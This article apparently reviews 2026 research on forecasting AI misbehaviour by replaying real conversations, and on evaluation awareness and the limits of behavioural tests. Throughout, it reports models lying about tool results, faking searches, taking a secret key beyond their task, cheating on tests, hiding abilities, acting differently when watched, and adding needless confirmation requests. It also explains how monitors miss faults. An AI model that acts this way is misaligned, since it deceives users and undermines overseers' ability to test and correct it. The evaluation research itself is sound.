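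### From old conversations to a forecast

Williams and colleagues describe five steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of messages that users sent to its current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and deletes the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
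4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list, fixes the instructions by which a judge model recognises each kind, and counts. If 20 of 100,000 replies show a certain fault, it forecasts a rate of 0.02% after release.
5. After release, the developer applies the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates with its forecasts.

Each test covers only one reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

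The last step is unusual because later events can show that a forecast was wrong, and the developer can then look for the reason. A failure rate on hand-written scenarios cannot be tested this way because it is not a prediction about real use.

### Coverage as sample size and detection

Williams and colleagues argue that replay largely splits coverage into the problems of replaying enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them. The evaluator does not need a list of the kinds of task, because a kind that makes up 1% of use will make up about 1% of the sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that coverage grows with computing power instead of the labour of writing tests. If so, replay avoids the human checking that limits the supply of AI-written scenarios.

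The sample still has to be very large to reveal rare faults. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's conversations, or 1 in 35,000, and checked this on about 700,000 conversations after release. By the rule of three, a fault that never appeared in that sample would have a rate below about 1 in 230,000. Their threshold is nearly seven times higher because they assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new kind of fault only after ten occurrences. A fault at the threshold rate should occur 20 times in the sample on average, and has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%.

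Before release, the sample was smaller. The researchers based the forecasts for GPT-5.4 on about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2. By the same standard, the threshold would be about 1 in 10,000, and a fault at that rate would occur 10,000 times in 100 million conversations. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages, but a sample of this size would contain only about one example of a fault that rare.

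A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for their true frequency. Like testing a known hazard directly, this requires someone to know what is likely to go wrong.

Noticing misbehaviour may be the harder problem. The calculation above assumes that the audit never misses a new kind of fault that appears at least ten times. The direct evidence for this assumption is one case, "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The audit found this fault in simulated conversations, but the researchers already knew about it and it was fairly common. They know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT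 over the four releases, although they might not know about a fault that their audits missed both before and after release.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder test of detection, on coding agents that OpenAI staff used. OpenAI removed one known kind of misalignment at a time from its monitor's instructions, then checked how the monitor rated real examples of that kind. Among cases the monitor had originally rated 3 on a severity scale from 0 to 4, 95% still received at least a 2, but fewer than half received at least a 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor could flag an unfamiliar kind of misalignment without a person seeing it. OpenAI was developing further monitoring stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

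### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to lies about tool results. They compared simulation with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its launch decisions. The other method assumes that each rate will be the same as for the previous model.

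Simulation was better than hard prompts at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink, in a comparison covering nine kinds of forbidden content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and hard prompts 7 times. In five of these cases only one method was right, and each time it was simulation. Three of the five concerned extremist content, where every model had a perfect score on the hard prompts, so those prompts could not predict a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and hard prompts 9 times, little better than guessing.

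Among the larger changes, simulation got the direction wrong only for sexual content, a common problem. It predicted that the rate would fall with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

Forecasts of the rates themselves were more mixed. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across all releases, with a few errors roughly ten times that size. The table gives some good and bad forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

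| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

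The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. A developer who trusted it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it tripled.

Over all 20 kinds, simulation did not beat the assumption that nothing would change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for 11 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. Without one kind, fabricated facts, its average would have been better than the assumption's. A test with only 20 kinds could easily miss a modest advantage, so the result does not support the method but is only weak evidence against it.

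Williams and colleagues point out that simulation had a smaller error than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favors simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on those kinds, and a developer cannot know before release which kinds will change that much. A fairer test uses only the forecasts of a change. On the paper's rounded figures, 8 of the 20 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and 5 of those 8 had the direction right.

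A developer can forecast more accurately by comparing simulations of the new and old models, because errors common to both cancel out. For harassment, simulation gave 38 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 37 for GPT-5.4. Both figures were far below the real rates of 56 and 63, but together they correctly suggested little change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses this comparison to forecast that sexual content would rise by 40% with GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar.

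The GPT-5.4 test was also less strict than one using only forecasts made before release. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March, improved their software after the launch and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later found errors in the figures for both simpler methods, and correcting them made simulation look worse by comparison.

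To find the source of the errors, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations from real use. The model and the requests were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come mainly from the simulation software. The software accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI has since changed it, and in the GPT-5.6 card the median error from this source was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content. But the changes made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, so the fifth step was not carried out for that release.

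### Whether replayed conversations look like tests

Real conversations contain few of the signs that models use to recognise tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete records as real use or evaluations. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of records from six groups of conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made many of the conventional tests recognisable.

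The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about being graded or monitored. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and between 0.8% and 76% of conventional tests. Replay therefore removes much of the distortion caused by this reasoning, at least when GPT-5.2 continues conversations it began. A newer model would be continuing another model's conversation, and the mismatch might prompt more such thoughts.

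### Agents with simulated tools

Replay is harder for an agent, because its next action depends on files, databases and websites that have changed since the original job. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second AI model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this second model the original transcript, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

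They tried this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the coding agent Codex. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of each job and had to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misalignment also roughly matched its real ones.

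OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a bigger step in capability. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one of the 34, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service to read Slack messages.

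A difference of that size is very unlikely to be chance, but part of it may come from how it was measured. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. A bigger problem is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and according to the same card, Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than its predecessors' did. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions are often visible without the reasoning, so this problem matters most for subtler faults.

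The replayed jobs also begin with work that older agents did. OpenAI samples only the new agent's next turn, which shows how Astra continues another agent's work but not what it would do over many hours of following its own plans. Ordinary staff work also offers few opportunities for rare kinds of misbehavior. In scenarios that the UK's AI Security Institute wrote to create such opportunities, Astra took malicious actions outside its assigned task in 60 of 499 simulated hacking exercises whose instructions did not mention internet access. These results are uncertain evidence about real use because Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulated, but a replay of routine coding would hardly have given it the opportunity to take such actions.

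### Uses that do not yet exist

If a new agent is the first that companies trust to run their payroll, no earlier conversation will contain that job, so replaying earlier conversations can't test it. This objection is central to the question about coverage, because replay would miss the uses that greater capability adds. Williams and colleagues accept that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning large changes in what a model lets people do.

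They reply that changed traffic has so far caused little error. They used GPT-5.4, in the same software, to replay conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so differences in the results came from differences in what people asked. The largest error from this source was about 2.5-fold, far smaller than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. Misbehaviour rates also typically varied more from week to week within one release than between successive releases, though OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions complicate that comparison.

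For ordinary chat, this is good evidence that records a few months old are a useful guide. But it covers only a small step, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart and served the same chat product. The GPT-5.4 conversations also came from the model's second and third weeks, when few people would have had time to develop new uses.

The main study also excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, developers' own products, Codex and conversations with attached files. New uses are most likely to begin in this traffic. The separate tests on agents used only the work of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI warns that these tests do not directly measure safety outside the company.

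Failures concentrated in new uses could also produce an error of only 2.5 times. If new kinds of task made up 1% of use, and the model failed in 1.5% of them and 0.01% of the old kinds, the overall failure rate would be about 2.5 times what a perfect replay of old traffic would predict. The new kinds would account for 60% of the failures.

With replay, the coverage gap depends on how much of the use after each release is new, rather than on how broad use is. If 2% of use after each release is of kinds missing from the previous records, the untested share at each launch stays near 2%, however broad use becomes. The gap widens if the share of new use grows from one release to the next. A developer could measure this after every launch by sorting old and new conversations by the same rule and counting the new kinds. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour after release,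 which does not measure new kinds of use, because a familiar fault can occur in an unfamiliar task.

### Replaying two-year-old public conversations

WildChat is a public collection of 1 million conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and agreed to share in return for free access. Researchers outside OpenAI can use it for replay, and it shows how well replay works when the records are much older than the model.

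Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecast rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent records. The method correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the models' reasoning from the judge, as an outside tester would have to, raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

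Old conversations can reveal a new model's faults even if those faults don't appear in them, but they must include the kind of request that triggers the faults. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) report in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although the original conversations were with much older models.

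Forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest in the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, since the average error across all kinds of misalignment was only a factor of 3.6. The larger errors for agent-related misbehaviour fit the objection, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and few resemble an agent's work. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's in other ways, so the dataset's age does not explain all of the extra error.

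Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four developers by how often a judge found any fault in their replies to WildChat messages. For the 11 models that had scores on both tests, this ranking almost exactly matched the one from Anthropic's Petri (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll do not know which of two explanations is right. Faults in everyday chat may reflect a general tendency that carries over to dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults, in which case its tests cover high-stakes behaviour less well than their scenarios suggest.

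### Widening the sample after launch

Some uses appear only once people have the new model. A developer can find them by releasing the model in stages, for example to its staff, then to selected customers and then to everyone, and checking the records of each stage before starting the next. OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before it released GPT-5.5. Some of the agent records it replayed came from staff using an earlier version of GPT-5.5, so those records could include uses that GPT-5.4 had not attracted. For Astra, OpenAI began with a period of restricted use inside the company. It now also monitors all of the model's tool use for outside users, so it can keep looking for faults after the last stage.

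The drawback is that some failures reach users before the developer finds them. Suppose a fault occurs once in 50,000 uses and, as in the GPT-5.4 study, an audit needs ten examples to detect it reliably. A first stage of 1 million uses would produce about 20 examples, which is almost certainly enough. Fixing the fault then would prevent about 2,000 failures in the next 100 million uses, but about 20 people would already have encountered it. A rarer fault takes longer to find, and about the same number of people encounter it before an audit can reliably detect it.

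Twenty wrong calculations may be acceptable, but not twenty deleted databases. A monitor that can recognise a single severe case would reduce the number, but the first case would still harm a real user unless the monitor could also block the action. The early users may also be unrepresentative of later ones. A company's engineers can often spot and undo an agent's mistake, and have little reason to try the scams or attacks that some members of the public will attempt.

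## When tested behaviour is evidence about untested use

A model may still refuse to help with a scam it was never tested on, for the same reason it refused similar requests in tests. A coverage gap is dangerous only to the extent that behaviour in tested cases does not carry over to untested ones.

Evaluators need less carry-over from tested to untested tasks if they choose the tests at random. Suppose people use a system for 1,000 equally common kinds of task, and an evaluator picks 300 of them at random and runs each once without a failure. By the rule of three, the average failure rate across all 1,000 kinds is probably below about 1%, whether or not the kinds have similar failure rates. About ten kinds could still fail every time. If every kind had the same failure rate, none could fail every time, and the evaluator could have learned as much from 300 runs on the kinds that are easiest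 to score. Evaluators tend to choose tests that are easy to score, so they rely heavily on carry-over.

Even full carry-over would not make long tasks safe, because a constant risk per step still adds up.

### Evidence that behaviour is general

If a model's dispositions are general, a small, varied sample of tests is enough to reveal them. Some of the best evidence that dispositions can be general comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model harmful in many unrelated ways.

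In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. They then used 320 prompts to try to provoke insults, stereotypes and harmful advice. They also asked the models to state their preferences in hypothetical situations and to rate themselves on traits such as honesty. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code and repeated the tests. The table gives average scores from 0 (harmless) to 1.

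| Training | Harmful replies | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training the models on wrong trivia answers raised their score for harmful replies tenfold, even though the trivia had little to do with insults or crime. Across 15 versions of the models, harmful replies had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-ratings. An evaluator who sampled a few varied situations would probably notice a model that had gone wrong this broadly.

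The results for the retrained models are less encouraging. Retraining on correct trivia answers cut stated harmful intentions by 90% but harmful replies by only 39%, so an evaluator who asked only about intentions would have thought the models were almost repaired. The 15 versions are also just three models at five stages of training. The correlations therefore show that the measures change together when researchers train a model strongly towards one kind of behaviour, which is weaker evidence about the smaller differences between ordinary models.

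OpenAI has some evidence that tested behaviour carries over to real use. After incidents with its long-running model, it built tests from the failures and found that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in deployment. But the tests closely resembled work in which the model had already failed, and OpenAI was strengthening its monitoring at the same time. The result is weak evidence that tested behaviour carries over to unfamiliar work.

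### Links between behaviours that tests miss

Two behaviours can be linked in a model even when its current behaviour shows no sign of the link. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, trained two fairly small open models on invented documents about fictional characters, each with two unrelated traits. One character loved quantum mechanics and wanted to conquer humanity. After this training, the models never expressed the second trait. When the researchers then trained the models to show an interest in quantum mechanics, the models began to say that their goal was to subjugate humanity. Across three characters and both models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of replies. It did not appear in models that had only the later training.

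An instruction could also bring the trait out without retraining. When the researchers told one of the models to show an interest in quantum mechanics, 47% of its replies expressed the aim of conquering humanity. An evaluator testing it without that instruction would have seen no such reply in 100, which by the rule of three seems to exclude rates above about 3%. A business could still trigger the behaviour with a harmless-looking line in its product's instructions.

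These links are narrow. Training on an interest in chemistry instead of quantum mechanics produced the second trait in only 10% of replies, and training on an interest in AI produced it in none. An evaluator could therefore try several similar conditions and miss the one that brings out the trait. Links can also form chains. When one set of documents paired traits A and B and another paired B and C, training on A alone brought out C in 64% to 100% of replies, though no document mentioned A and C together.

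The experiment supports both sides of the dispute. It shows that one bad behaviour can be a symptom of others, which the case for carry-over depends on, but evaluators may not know which conditions trigger the others. Hahm and colleagues created the links on purpose, so their results do not show how common hidden links are in ordinary models.

Another experiment is evidence against models having a single general disposition to follow rules. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, describes how Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule that meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. Averaged over 32 values, the models' compliance differed by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether they were told that someone might monitor their answers. About a quarter of the variation in these differences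 came from the particular pairing of model and value. An evaluator who found that a model obeyed a rule to set aside sympathy when unwatched therefore could not assume that it would obey a rule to set aside autonomy. Some of the variation may come from wording, because the researchers phrased the rule differently for each value.

### Chance gaps and gaps that behaviour follows

Evaluators leave some cases untested by chance, and the system's behaviour in those cases is unrelated to the omission. Testing a larger sample shrinks this kind of gap. In other untested cases, the system behaves worse because the situation does not look like a test. More tests of the same sort do not shrink this second kind of gap, because those tests still look like tests.

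Suppose a model does harm in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary uses, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, 10,000 test runs will show about ten cases of harm. If it recognises 90% of them, the runs will show about one, with a 37% chance of none. If it recognises them all, the runs will show no harm, however many there are.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, a clean record is weaker evidence, just as it is when a scoring check misses some failures. If recognition would suppress failures in 90% of runs, the evaluator needs ten times as many runs as the rule of three suggests. More runs can therefore make up for partial recognition, provided the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use. They may not be, because if a model recognises dramatic scenarios more easily than dull ones, the tests it doesn't recognise will tend to be those with the least at stake.

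### How often models recognise tests

Developers measure evaluation awareness in different ways, so their figures are most useful for comparing models from the same company. In one experimental OpenAI training run from September 2025, the rate at which the model reasoned about being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. OpenAI has since written that evaluation awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

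Anthropic now looks for awareness of testing inside the model, so its measurement does not depend on what the model writes. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge found such an effect in 43% of that model's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema finds the card's wording too confusing to be sure how common awareness is overall.

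If 1,000 test runs show no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the model's recognition that it was being tested would have hidden failures in 43% of those runs, the bound rises only to about 0.5%. The evidence is modestly weaker if the other 57% include the highest-stakes scenarios.

Other developers' models show the same tendency. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, although the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time and concludes that the similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That could be right, but behaviour in real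 use could also have stayed the same or improved.

Capability probably causes some of the increase. OpenAI says that its models get better at detecting tests with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More powerful models more easily notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour, so they can recognise a setting as artificial even if it looked realistic to earlier models.

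The gap that matters for safety can therefore widen even if people's use of AI and the list of tested tasks both stay the same. This also limits how long evaluators can use an old alignment test. Williams and colleagues found that replayed conversations are much harder to recognise than conventional tests, but inconsistent tool replies can still reveal that they are tests.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

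If a model recognised every test but still behaved exactly as it does in real use, the tests would be as informative as if it had recognised none. cheema calls this evaluation invariance and criticises Anthropic for not estimating the direction or size of the effect that knowing it is being tested has on Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models at OpenAI behaved in a test and in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it comes across, and the real cases were comparable situations in anonymised records of the coding agent Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, Infobae reports, so the test made them look less safe than they were in practice. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and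 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to affect its behaviour more than recognising that it is being tested. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings. They succeeded in 22.8% of runs where they thought the purpose was to resist malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they mistook a genuine warning for a planted one. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models that they were being evaluated, the success rate did not change significantly, but stating the right or wrong purpose moved it substantially in opposite directions.

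The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and the test covered just six models. It made the models look worse than they were, but a test whose purpose is obvious could make a model look better than it is, for the same reason.

One newer model seems to behave better when told that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% to 7% of runs, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line would underestimate how often it cheats without the line by a factor of about five.

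Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across all of peralice's tasks that tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, and peralice has the impression that it exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, much of the apparent improvement is limited to tests that look like traps. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

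Capability tests can also give distorted results when a model recognises that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model might hide a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released or is monitored less. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

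### Why passing a test does not identify an aligned model

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, a February paper, presents a proof that behavioural tests cannot distinguish an aligned model from one that only matches it under test. The proof has three assumptions:

1. The evaluator observes behaviour in a finite set of situations.
2. A model's behaviour may depend on clues about whether it is in a test.
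3. Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation, given the clues available there, but differently in some untested ones.

If two models have the same probability of producing any given set of test records, an evaluator with only those records can't tell which model produced them. A pass only narrows the possibilities to models that would pass.

The proof is short because the third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The argument holds even for models that cannot recognise tests, because any finite test leaves some situations out. It does not establish how probable the misaligned model is. Someone who believes that dispositions are general can accept every step and still think training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well in thousands of varied tests and badly elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro describes the result as conditional and does not claim that behavioural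 tests are useless.

To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small one, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when explicit signals indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the signals were less explicit. Because the model was deliberately trained to behave this way, the experiment does not show that ordinary training would have the same result.

Another of Santos-Grueiro's examples shows why the choice of tests can matter more than their number. An agent must cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids lava everywhere, another needs the guardrails to find its way, and a third takes a dangerous shortcut when it sees few guardrails. All three can pass every test, and another million layouts with guardrails would not distinguish them. If half the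 test layouts lacked guardrails, an agent that always fails without them would have about a 0.1% chance of passing ten chosen at random.

Evaluators can therefore weaken the argument by removing the clues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much they can matter. Let V be the largest difference between test and real use in the probability of any action. Let I be the information that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units and with both equally likely beforehand. Then

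V ≤ √(2I)

The model can act only on differences it can detect. If a clue points to the right answer 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points. At 51%, the limit is about 2 points.

Even a difference of 2 percentage points could matter, since a model might do harm in 2% of real uses and never in a test. Tests that look for rare dangers are also hard to make realistic. A test suite full of opportunities for sabotage differs from ordinary work, so its content can reveal to the model that it is being tested.

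Evidence from outside the tests also weakens the argument. Two models that behave alike in a test may differ internally, although Santos-Grueiro notes that researchers have not yet established which internal features correspond to robust alignment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and deployment, which can reveal differences that fixed tests miss.

### Failures after a passed test

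OpenAI and other developers have reported that some AI agents acted outside their authorised scope in 2026. Ordinary businesses also report failures their tests did not predict. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) describes a June survey of 157 firms. Half had released an agent or other AI feature in the past year that passed internal evaluations and then caused a failure that affected customers, and a quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation.

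The survey does not show how often a passed test is misleading, because the published figures leave out how many features each firm released. Half of firms had at least one failure, which would mean that half of all features failed if each firm released one, but only about 7% if each released ten. Failures also seem to cluster in certain firms. If all firms had the same risk and failures were independent, at most about 15% of firms would have had more than one failure, but the survey reported a quarter. This may be because some firms test less well or release more features.

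Respondents also chose to take part, and all worked at companies with at least 100 employees. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* therefore treats the results as directional, not precise. Even among the firms that responded, more than half could have had such failures, since only about a quarter of firms check the quality of live traffic in real time and the rest may miss some failures.

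The weakness that firms cited most often, named by 29%, was that evaluations match real outcomes poorly. Poor coverage could be a cause, although VentureBeat's headline calls this a problem of "reality-alignment" and "not a coverage problem". A firm whose agent fails on a request that nobody thought to test would also say that its evaluations matched reality poorly. To separate the causes, the firms would have to check whether each failure involved a kind of task that their tests included.

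VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of firms that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled in July, while the share that had seen such a failure stayed just under half. If the July survey also asked about the past year, the share that had seen a failure could hardly have changed in a month. The increase in trust came mainly from firms that had not yet had a failure. Some of them may have better tests, but others may have released too few agents to find out whether their tests are reliable.
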